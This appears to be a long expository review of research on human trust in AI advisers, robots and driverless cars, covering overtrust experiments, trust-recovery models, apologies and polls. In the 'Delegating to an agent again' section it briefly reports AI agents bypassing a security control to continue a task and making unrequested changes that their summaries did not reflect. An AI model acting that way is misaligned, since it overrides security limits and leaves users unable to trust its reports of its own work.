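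These percentages are high partly because the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate how often people would switch by chance as $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is a person's confidence in their first answer. Average confidence was about 20 percent, which gives a chance rate of 40 percent. People therefore still followed the adviser that had always been wrong more often than chance would predict, even when they had seen the correct answers.

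The third experiment was a stiffer test. It had 420 students, whom the researchers assigned at random to get feedback or not, and left out the half-right adviser. The fifth question was now one that the participant had answered correctly with great confidence, 95 percent on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Chance switching falls to about 3 percent. The share of participants who gave up their correct answer was:

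| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people clearly told the advisers apart. The 21 percent is not significantly above chance, so people who knew that the adviser had been wrong four times largely ignored it. Without feedback, the bad adviser did at least as well as the good one. Its ten-point lead is not meaningful by itself, because the two groups had only 97 people and the lead amounts to about five of them. With so few people, the experiment can't rule out a slight ability to detect a bad adviser without feedback, but the second experiment found no sign of one either.

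Some participants noticed false claims. Across the four experiments, an adviser arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood when participants were 90 percent confident in their own answer, and of about one point when they were 50 percent confident. Without feedback, though, participants rejected some of an adviser's wrong answers and then listened to it just as readily on the next question. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own view but not to decide that the adviser was unreliable.

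This differs from some earlier work on advice, in which people learned how good an adviser was without being told the answers. Jones and colleagues cite a study in which advisers estimated the dates of historical events. Someone who hears that the United States constitution dates from 1450 can doubt the adviser without any feedback. A choice between two answers reveals less about the adviser, and a fluent explanation can make a bad answer sound sensible.

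Feedback did not protect people from wrong advice, either. The good adviser in the third experiment was right four times and then wrong, so it is a fair model of a system that works until conditions change. Two thirds of those who had seen it succeed gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38 percent of those who had not seen the results. The first group's trust matched the adviser's record, but they could not tell from that record whether its next answer would be right.

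The fourth experiment compared the model with human advisers, using 386 American adults, some of whom played the adviser. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Over all the questions, people settled on the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and a human adviser's 65 percent. The AI already had an advantage in the first conversation, when neither had a record. On the last question, people settled on the AI's answer 90 percent of the time if its record was perfect and 55 percent if it was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent. People seem to have begun with high trust in the AI and lowered it when they saw it fail.

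People's ratings of the adviser did not always match their behavior. In the first experiment, 61 percent of participants followed the always-wrong adviser, but shortly afterward participants rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7. They also could not tell whether it was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

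There are good reasons not to apply the percentages to everyday life. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and most were students at one American university. Each had five short conversations in a single session, with models that OpenAI released in 2025. The adviser was instructed to argue for its answer, whereas an ordinary assistant's errors are usually unintended, and it might give up its position more easily. Participants received either authoritative feedback or none, while everyday feedback is often late or ambiguous. These limits give little reason to doubt the main contrast, which appeared between the first two experiments and again in the third, where participants were randomly assigned.

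### Following a robot through smoke

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues, then mostly at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published a study of overtrust in robots during a staged evacuation. A robot controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a meeting room, sometimes by a roundabout route that made it look incompetent. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. Outside the room, the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteer had come in by. All 26 volunteers followed it, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes before. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

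This seems worse than the result of Jones and colleagues, because these volunteers had seen the robot fail. But in later work by the same group, which simulated evacuations through a virtual maze on a computer screen, people who had experienced bad guidance from a robot trusted it much less and tended to stop using it. One possible reason for the difference is that smoke and an alarm leave little time to reflect. Another is that volunteers in a university building may have assumed that the robot was part of the safety equipment, or that researchers would not let them come to harm, in which case they were trusting the people behind the robot. Researchers still treat overtrust as a practical danger, and *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites Robinette's group on how it leads people to rely on systems that may fail.

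Such cases also occur among professionals outside the laboratory. Lee and See mention the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft.

### Failures that people can see

In the experiments, people followed advisers that were wrong every time, which contradicts the general causal claim that people will not trust a system unless it is robust. The findings fit a narrower claim, that performance changes trust when people can see the results and recognise them as good or bad. The staged evacuation suggests that this claim has exceptions when people are under pressure.

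A lack of robustness is especially easy to miss, because it shows only when conditions change. Suppose a driverless taxi handles everything except one situation that arises on one ride in a thousand. A commuter who takes 200 rides a year has a probability of $0.999^{200}$, or about 82 percent, of never meeting it in that time. Out of 1,000 such commuters, about 820 would end the year with the same experience as passengers of a perfectly robust taxi, and no reason of their own to trust it less. Only the other 180, and anyone who hears from them, would have grounds for doubt. (What a bad experience does to their trust is a separate matter.)

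The causal reading should therefore hold better for machines whose failures are obvious than for those that give advice. Every passenger knows when a taxi has stopped in the road, but a wrong answer about tax, diet or the law looks just like a right one, and its consequences may come months later or have several possible causes. The Air Canada customer found out about the chatbot's mistake only when the airline refused his refund request.

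## What a failure does to trust and how trust recovers

Trust usually falls when people notice a failure and usually rises again if the system then works. Whether public trust requires robustness depends on how large and how fast these changes are. A fragile system could keep people's trust for years if a few good days always repaired the damage, but hardly any system would be trusted if a single failure ended trust permanently.

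### A running count

One simple model treats trust as a running count of successes and failures. A person has a number $a$, which grows with every success they see, and a number $b$, which grows with every failure. Their trust is the chance they give the system of succeeding next time:

$$\text{trust}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The starting values represent what the person believed before using the system. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, add a weight $w_s$ to $a$ after each success and a weight $w_f$ to $b$ after each failure, so a failure can count for more than a success.

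Suppose a nurse starts with $a=2$ and $b=1$ for the hospital's delivery robot, and that each success adds 1 and each failure adds 3. (These weights are invented.)

| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any deliveries | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| After eight successes | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| After one failure | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| After 30 more successes | 40 | 4 | 0.91 |

One failure undoes most of what eight successes had gained, and it takes 30 more to make up the loss. To restore the nurse's trust, $a$ has to return to ten times $b$, and the failure has added 3 to $b$. In general, with $a$ and $b$ as they stood before the failure, the number of successes needed is:

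$$n=\frac{w_f}{w_s}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

If the nurse's trust had been 0.5 before the failure, three successes would have restored it, but at 0.99 she would have needed 297. The model therefore predicts that the more a system is trusted, the longer it takes to regain that trust after a failure. The size of the drop depends on the length of the record. If the nurse had reached 0.91 with $a=100$ and $b=10$, the same failure would have lowered her trust only to 0.88, though she would still need 30 successes to return to 0.91.

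Trust eventually settles down in this model. For a system that always succeeds with probability $r$, it approaches:

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}$$

With the nurse's weights, a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time ends up with a trust score of 0.75. Anyone who counts failures more heavily than successes will therefore undertrust a system whose reliability stays the same, no matter how much experience they have with it.

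Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability stays constant, but a robot that lacks robustness performs differently as conditions change. Suppose a passenger's taxi stalls in a blackout and the passenger then takes 30 rides on ordinary days. With the nurse's numbers, trust returns to 0.91, although those rides provide no evidence of how the taxi would behave in the next blackout. A more careful passenger would keep a separate count for each kind of condition.

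A long record also makes the model slow to reflect a change. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 successful deliveries, so $a=1{,}002$ and $b=1$, and a rebuilt corridor then makes it fail every time. The nurse's trust would stay above 0.5 for about 1,000 more deliveries. Real people would surely notice sooner, so they must give recent events more weight than the model does.

### Do failures always weigh more?

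To estimate the weights, Guo and Yang used data from an existing experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' threat detector was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, the fitted weight was larger for a failure than for a success. Guo and Yang show the weights only as a plot and give no typical ratio. One of their illustrations uses 50 for a failure and 20 for a success, but these are example values they did not measure.

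Given a person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. The model did not fit some people well, because their trust rose and fell far more than it allows. It also did not fit four people who almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did.

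Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, also found large differences between people. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching for survivors and reported each rise or fall in their trust. About 33 percent were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8 percent were the reverse. The other 59 percent were "ambivalent". Their trust faded at about the same rate in good and bad spells, though the model fitted to them still reacted more strongly to a bad spell. A bad spell meant only that the swarm was finding survivors more slowly than before, a much milder failure than a stalled taxi.

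Trust can grow overall even if a failure affects it more than a success does, because a good system fails rarely. In the computer simulation *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, a failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success. When robots succeeded 90 percent of the time, the total loss of trust was only 13 percent of the total gain. No humans took part, so the result shows what follows from assuming that ratio, not that the ratio is correct.

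### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

Some researchers measure trust by asking people to risk money, because people can give a trust rating without risking anything. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

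If the error rate stayed the same, a tool that fails 10 percent of the time would be worth 90 percent of 50 cents, or 45 cents. The average bids were much lower:

| Errors seen | Break-even bid | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 cents | 27 cents | 54% |
| 30% | 35 cents | 24 cents | 48% |
| 50% | 25 cents | 21 cents | 42% |

People bid less when they had seen more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20 cents. They greatly undervalued the best version and bid close to the right price for the worst. A running count that weights successes and failures equally gives the same bids if people began as though they had already seen the tool succeed nine times and fail 14 times. The bids can therefore be explained without giving failures extra weight. On that reading, people began with doubts that ten examples changed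 only a little.

Some people may instead have bid low because they dislike gambling. Participants also had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, after watching the tool follow somebody else's, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

Anthis and colleagues found average bids of 23 cents after errors on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after errors on the most complex, a difference that could easily be chance. They had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, since a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. People who rarely read or watch anything about AI may be an exception, because after five errors on easy tasks they bid 9 cents less than people who often do. The researchers found this while exploring the data, so it needs a separate test.

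### Betting on a robot arm

Some failures may do more damage than others. In an online study, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, asked 326 people to bet $2 at a time either on a robot arm or on the toss of a coin. The robot's task was to put a disposable plastic bottle in a bin. People also rated their confidence in each bet from 1 to 5, which gives a scale from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). After the first bet, each person watched one of 11 videos and then bet again. For the groups that saw a failure alone, or a success alone, the average change was:

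| What the robot did | Change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos flask in the bin | +0.19 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | +1.31 |

Trust fell most when the robot's grip slipped or it froze, and much less when it smoothly did the wrong thing. In a real kitchen, the wrong action might do more harm, since a robot that fails to grip a bottle leaves it where it was, while one that bins a flask throws away somebody's property. But people were betting on whether the robot would succeed next time, and a robot that can lift a flask can probably lift a bottle.

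Of the people who saw the thermos video, 42 percent said that the robot had put the plastic bottle in the bin, probably because a thermos looks a lot like a bottle and the robot carried it smoothly to the right place. The plastic bottle was still on the table, but viewers had to look for it. Violette and colleagues suggest that the resemblance also helps explain why the thermos damaged trust less than the stapler did, and that some viewers gave the robot partial credit for reaching the right destination.

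The ranking is tentative. If all five failures had the same effect, differences this large would arise by chance 3.4 percent of the time. Correcting for the three tests the researchers ran raised that figure to 6.8 percent, above the 5 percent threshold they had set in advance. Each failure video had only about 30 viewers.

The evidence for recovery is stronger. Five of the groups saw the robot fail and then succeed in the same video, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people who saw only a success. Everyone then watched two more successes, after which 95 percent bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People who had first seen only a failure averaged 3.88, which was higher than at the start but lower than the others' 4.58, so the failure still had a small effect.

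That is much faster than the nurse's weights would predict. With those weights, a failure on the first delivery lowers trust from 0.67 to 0.33, and the next two successes raise it only to 0.5. One participant reasoned that the two successes showed the robot's error "has been resolved". Two successes are weak evidence, because a robot that still failed one time in five would succeed twice in a row 64 percent of the time.

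The videos were short and showed a single task, with the bottle in easy reach each time. Nobody was in the room with the robot or had to clean up after it, and the most anyone could lose on a bet was $2. People may react more strongly to a failure that wastes their afternoon, or be less patient with a robot they can switch off.

### Are people harder on machines than on humans?

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name *algorithm aversion* to people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and to judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. For example, if a forecasting program is wrong one time in ten and a human forecaster one time in five, someone who switches to the human after the program's first mistake will get wrong forecasts twice as often.

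Later researchers found cases of the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. Anthis and colleagues, summarising this work, write that people's preference depends on whether the task seems objective or a matter of taste, whether they can overrule the algorithm, and whether they are told it is a novice or an expert. They add that much of the evidence comes from simple tools with only two or a few possible answers, and may not apply to AI that generates text and images.

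Both patterns can occur together. When Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers, a flawed record reduced the AI's influence far more than the humans', yet people followed the flawed AI at least as often as a human with a perfect record. In the bidding experiment, people undervalued the tool at every error rate but reacted too weakly to the errors. The claim that people avoid algorithms that err describes neither result very well. An aversion to errors also differs from a general doubt about AI, which a good record may remove.

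### Apologies, explanations and better performance

After a system fails, its makers can try to regain trust by improving it or by having it apologise. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested an apology with 30 people and a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a wall. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failure. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering about 44 percent of the loss. When the robot's job was to count bricks instead, trust recovered 38 percent of the loss.

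Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. Ratings of the robot's friendliness recovered strongly, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly. Among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the apology for the failed delivery. Some of them said that on a noisy building site, with little time, they would rather have immediate action than an apology.

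The share of participants who would have given the robot a similar task again also fell quickly, from 90 percent after one failure to 63 percent after two. Similarly, in the running count, two failures in a row lower the nurse's trust in her robot from 0.91 to 0.59, and she needs 60 successes to return to 0.91. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *When Robots Say No* that Esterwood and Robert tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations after repeated failures, and that none restored trust to its earlier level.

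A comparison of words with performance comes from Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. In their online game, people could send a robot to deliver medicine or steer it themselves, for 60 deliveries. The robot succeeded 75 percent of the time and gave one of four messages after a failure. The researchers inferred from people's choices whether their trust was high or low, and estimated how often it changed:

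| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21% | 100% |
| Failure, with a long explanation | 10% | 74% |
| Failure, with an apology and a promise | 4% | 67% |
| Failure, with a short explanation | 0% | 83% |
| Failure, with a denial of blame | 0% | 88% |

A success was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message. Denial protected existing trust best, perhaps because it put the blame elsewhere. The researchers warn against using it when the robot is at fault. These estimates come from only 16 people, and the robot always gave a message after a failure, so they do not show whether any message is better than none.

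People with low trust sent the robot only about half the time, and their trust never recovered when they steered it themselves. Avoiding a system removes the chance to find out that it has improved. If they kept sending the robot only half the time, regaining high trust would take about 13 deliveries on average, leaving explanations aside, but fewer than five successes would be enough if they sent it every time and it kept working.

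These people's trust may not have needed repair. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average, while steering it by hand always earned 30. The robot was worth sending only if it succeeded at least 87 percent of the time. People with high trust sent it on more than 90 percent of deliveries, so they overtrusted it unless they put a high value on the saved effort. In this game, a message that restored trust would have lowered the user's score.

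An explanation seems most useful when people have misunderstood what happened. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner that at one point refused to come and help. The robot told half the players only that it was busy, and told the others, truthfully, that it had to help someone leave the building. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from about 8 to below 5 in both groups, so the explanation did little to limit the initial drop. But by the end, trust had returned to 7.89 among players who got the explanation and only to 6.21 among the rest, although the robot behaved the same way in both groups. The explanation corrected a mistaken belief about the robot's priorities. It is less clear that an explanation would or should restore trust when the robot can't do the job.

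### Does one system's failure lower trust in others?

A failure is evidence about other systems that share its cause. If two airlines build their chatbots on the same language model and one chatbot invents a refund rule, the other airline's customers have reason to worry. They have less reason if the error came from an out-of-date document on the first airline's website. People keeping a running count could add part of a failure's weight to their counts for similar systems. If one maker's robot failed and the nurse counted that failure against another maker's robot at a third of the usual weight, her trust in the second robot would fall from 0.91 to 0.83.

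The game by Mangalindan and colleagues gives a hint that one robot's failure can lower people's trust in another. Each delivery used a robot with a different name, and a failure by one made people less likely to send the next. However, the robots all belonged to one fleet, and the researchers assumed in their model that trust carries over between them.

A failure can also lower trust in one party while barely affecting trust in another. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan their courses with a simulated academic adviser, who overlooked an invalid choice in some groups. In some of these groups an AI assistant caught the error, and everyone ended up with a valid timetable. Trust in the adviser was lower after an error, while trust in the assistant hardly changed, even when it had caught the mistake.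 Because a human erred and the AI corrected, the experiment does not show how the failure of one AI system affects trust in another.

### Delegating to an agent again

Trusting an AI agent again often means giving it another task. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues sorted complaints on Reddit into 23 kinds of failure. They then asked 73 experienced users to read short stories about five kinds each and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to give an agent another task after each failure.

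People were most deterred by an agent that bypassed a security control to continue its task. This failure's average rating was 2.14, about 0.9 points below the others. People also thought the most serious failures would be the hardest to notice. Only five of the 17 people who rated the security failure said it had happened to them, though others may have experienced it without knowing.

People who had experienced a given failure were nearly 0.9 points more willing to delegate again than those who only thought it plausible, and they considered it less serious. Mittal and colleagues relate this to a known pattern in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have experienced. People who have dealt with a failure may also have learned how to contain it.

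But the study recruited only people who still used agents often. It missed anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience, which would make the experienced users look more forgiving than they are. Participants also rated imagined situations, and only 14 to 17 people judged each kind of failure.

The participants' accounts of what they did next are more informative than the ratings. One participant called a failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, but had thrown away the agent's unrequested changes, redone the repair by hand and begun to check every later change instead of relying on the agent's summary.

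## Whether people use systems they do not trust

People can keep using an AI agent after they stop trusting it, for example by checking every change it makes. Polls suggest that many people use AI without trusting it. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, found that 51 percent had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 percent in April 2025. But only 21 percent thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, about the same as the 22 percent a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025).

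While 51 percent of adults had used AI for research, only 21 percent trusted it most of the time, so at least 30 percent had used it without that level of trust. Trust in this sense was not a precondition for use, and it cannot explain the increase in use. Public opinion worsened as use grew, with 55 percent now expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent. The 51 percent figure includes people who tried a chatbot once and never went back, though.

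The answers about trust are also ambiguous. Quinnipiac asked how much of the time people think they can trust AI's information, which is close to asking how often it is right. Someone who answered "only some of the time", as 49 percent did, may trust AI about the right amount, since it sometimes makes things up. Two Quinnipiac academics have interpreted the figures differently. In 2025 the computer scientist Brian O'Neill called the low trust "reassuring", a sign of healthy scepticism. In 2026 Chetan Jaiswal called the contradiction between use and trust "striking".

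Quinnipiac also asked people to imagine proof that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Eighty-one percent would still want both an AI and a human to read their scans, 14 percent would want only the human, and 3 percent only the AI. O'Neill attributes the 95 percent's preference for human involvement to a lack of trust, but only the 14 percent clearly preferred the less accurate reader. The 81 percent may want both because two readers can catch more tumours than one. If the AI misses 5 tumours in 100, a radiologist misses 10, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 tumour in 200. A second reader also offers some protection if the AI's accuracy drops on a particular hospital's scans.

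### Trust and use around the world

The gap also exists outside the United States. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), 66 percent said they used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. So at least 20 percent reported using AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

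That calculation is less reliable than the one for Quinnipiac's poll because Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Someone asked about hiring could be wary of software that rejects job applicants and still use a chatbot every day.

Comparisons between countries give some indirect support to the causal claim that people will not trust or adopt a system that isn't robust. People in emerging economies trust AI more than people in advanced ones (57 percent against 39) and also use it more (80 percent against 58). Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) plots trust against use at work, with India and Nigeria highest on both and the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany low on both. But use may build trust, or a younger population may raise both, which would also explain the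 correlation. In both emerging and advanced economies, the share of people who use AI is also about 20 percentage points larger than the share who trust it.

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries accepted an invitation to be interviewed by an AI. Their most common concern was unreliability, which 27 percent raised, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22 percent. Thirty-seven percent said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22 percent said that AI helps them decide. Of those who complained, 79 percent had experienced the problem themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it, yet lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had improved their decisions.

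All of these people were still using Claude, so unreliability had not driven them away, though it may have driven away others whom Anthropic could not interview. Concern about jobs, rather than the most common worry, best predicted people's overall opinion of AI.

### Why doubtful users keep going

One reason is that checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. Suppose a task takes $H$ minutes by hand, the AI needs $a$ minutes to answer, and the user needs $c$ minutes to check. If the answer is right, with probability $p$, the user is done, and otherwise does the task by hand. The tool saves time on average when:

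$$a+c+(1-p)H<H,\quad\text{so } p>\frac{a+c}{H}$$

A spreadsheet formula might take 20 minutes to write by hand. If an AI writes one in a minute and testing it takes three, using the AI saves time on average as long as it is right more than one time in five. Few people would call a tool with that success rate trustworthy, and the user hardly relies on it, because they test every formula before using it.

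If checking takes 15 minutes, though, the tool has to be right more than 80 percent of the time to save time, and if checking takes as long as doing the work, the tool never saves time. One American told Anthropic's interviewer that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax". Slow or difficult checking may be the more common situation. The AP-NORC Center's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a national poll from July and August, found that only 20 percent of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

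Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said that AI had led them to make mistakes at work. People who use AI output unchecked are relying on it fully, even if they tell pollsters they do not trust it. Skipping the check can still make sense when errors are easy to fix. With a tool that is right nine times in ten, skipping the check on the 20-minute task saves time on average as long as a mistake takes less than about three hours to fix. A clumsy sentence in an email takes far less time than that, but a wrong figure in a tax return may take far more.

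In other cases people have little choice. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so someone who wants only the links may read the summary anyway. Some employers require staff to use AI, and others pressure them without requiring it. Half of the employees in the Melbourne survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use it. Compulsion can't fully explain employees' use of AI, however, because many chose free public tools over the ones their employer provided.

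Some of the gap between trust and use may also be only apparent. Gillespie and colleagues found that people trust AI's technical ability to give useful output more than they trust its safety, security or effect on society, and they think this helps to explain why wary people use it. If trust is always trust to do something, a person who uses a chatbot to summarise a report but does not trust it with private data may still be using it only for what they trust it to do.

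These explanations work less well for a moving vehicle. A passenger cannot check the car's decision to cross a junction before the car acts on it, and a mistake may injure someone. Some live services have the same problem. When an emergency caller speaks to the dispatcher through an automatic interpreter, nobody has time to check the translation, and an error could send the ambulance to the wrong street. Lack of choice, however, can keep people using even time-critical systems. Shoppers keep paying by card after an outage because the shop takes nothing else, and if a city replaced its night buses with driverless ones, some people would ride them because they had no other way home.

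### Driverless cars

Most Americans can still easily avoid driverless taxis, and most do. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 71 percent would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43 percent who would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 5 percent had ever ridden in one. Unlike the figures for chatbots, these are compatible with the idea that people need to trust a system before they use it. Seven percent would be extremely or very comfortable and another 16 percent somewhat comfortable, so all the riders could have come from these two groups.

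Still, some people ride for reasons other than confidence in the driving. In a Los Angeles survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, only 9 percent rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. But 23 percent rated them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 percent for Uber and Lyft. LAist reports that women in particular feel safer in a Waymo. A woman going home alone at night could reasonably pick the driverless car even if she thinks it is more likely to crash.

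People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more positive than people who have not. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of non-riders. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) found a similar contrast among 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, as did *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), a study of robotaxi customers by the market research firm JD Power.

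| Survey | What people rated | Had ridden | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power | Confident in fully automated vehicles | 76% | 20% |

People choose whether to ride in driverless cars, so the greater comfort Pew found among riders does not by itself show that riding creates trust. The same figures could arise even if riding never changed anyone's mind. Imagine 1,000 adults, 70 of them very comfortable with driverless cars. If 20 of those 70 have taken a ride, and so have 30 of the other 930, then 20 of the 50 riders (40 percent) are very comfortable, compared with 50 of the 950 non-riders (5 percent). These percentages match Pew's, although the very comfortable adults in this example were only about nine times as likely as the others to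 try a ride.

Riders differ from other people in age, education and how often they use ride-hailing. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8 percent of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 65 and over. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1 percent had, compared with 3.1 percent of those with some college or an associate degree. YipitData (2026), which analyses people's electronic receipts, found that 268 Waymo riders averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips in the first half of 2025, compared with 12.9 for Uber customers in the same areas who never rode Waymo.

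Riding probably has some effect, but these surveys cannot show how much. In JD Power's 2024 study, even among people who had never ridden, 34 percent of those living in robotaxi cities were confident, compared with 20 percent of the general population. Living near the cars might raise confidence by itself, although companies may also pick cities where they expect a welcome. A better test would give out free rides by lottery and compare all the winners, including those who never used their ride, with all the losers.

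### Opinion after the blackout

Opinion of autonomous vehicles in San Francisco was improving before the blackout of December 2025. *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), from the local advocacy group GrowSF, reported 67 percent support, up from 44 percent in 2023. Supporters' main reason was the cars' safe driving. In a 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported by Mass Transit, 42 percent called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18 percent were negative and 39 percent had mixed feelings.

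The drop from 67 to 42 percent doesn't mean that Waymo lost a third of its supporters because of the blackout, since the *Chronicle* let people choose a mixed answer. Some months after hundreds of cars had stalled in the streets, more than twice as many voters were positive as negative. Among moderates, 54 percent were in favour and 10 percent against, while among progressives 25 percent were in favour and 30 percent against. Both groups had lived through the same blackout, so the difference must have other causes, such as concern about drivers' jobs. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports a YouGov poll in which more people in Britain, too, worried about jobs than about safety.

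National figures do not show a collapse either. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found in September that 25 percent of Americans were enthusiastic about driverless cars, and its *Driverless Cars* (2026) found 32 percent the following May. Gallup found that the share who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026.

JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a flatter trend. Its 100-point index of comfort and willingness to buy was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026, although the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent between 2024 and 2026. The index excludes people who don't own vehicles, who have more use for a taxi.

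JD Power's respondents named robustness among their worries. Fifty-eight percent mentioned how the cars handle emergencies, and 51 percent mentioned bad weather, heavy traffic and other difficult conditions. In a YouGov poll of 1,002 adults, 29 percent said they would feel comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, which is a reasonable condition for a system that struggles in snow. But 53 percent said they would not feel comfortable under any conditions, and 78 percent would pick a human driver at the same price and convenience. More robust cars might win over much of the 29 percent, but judging by people's own answers, it is less clear that they would persuade the 53 percent.

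People's opinion of a company and their interest in its service can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while "consideration" of it rose faster. Search Engine Journal's *AI Brand Preference Now Splits By Generation* says consideration measures whether people would think about a brand the next time they are in the market for what it sells, and calls this a "soft, aspirational question". It doesn't measure whether people ride, but it is closer to use than an impression is. As Waymo opens in more cities, more people have a reason to consider it, and they may not be the same people who have come to like it less.

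### What polls about trust measure

Pollsters use "trust" to mean several different things. Quinnipiac's question concerns how often information is right, while Pew's question about comfort also reflects fear and unfamiliarity. To rank trusted brands, the polling firm Morning Consult asks whether a brand will "do what is right", and the washing-up liquid Dawn ranked first in 2026, according to Marketing Brew's *Dawn is the most trusted brand for the second year* (2026). In a survey by Anthropic, 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That question measures trust in institutions, and someone who distrusts AI companies could still believe nearly everything a chatbot tells them.

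Trust in the same system also varies with what is at stake. In JD Power's 2026 survey, 54 percent had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31 percent to transport children.

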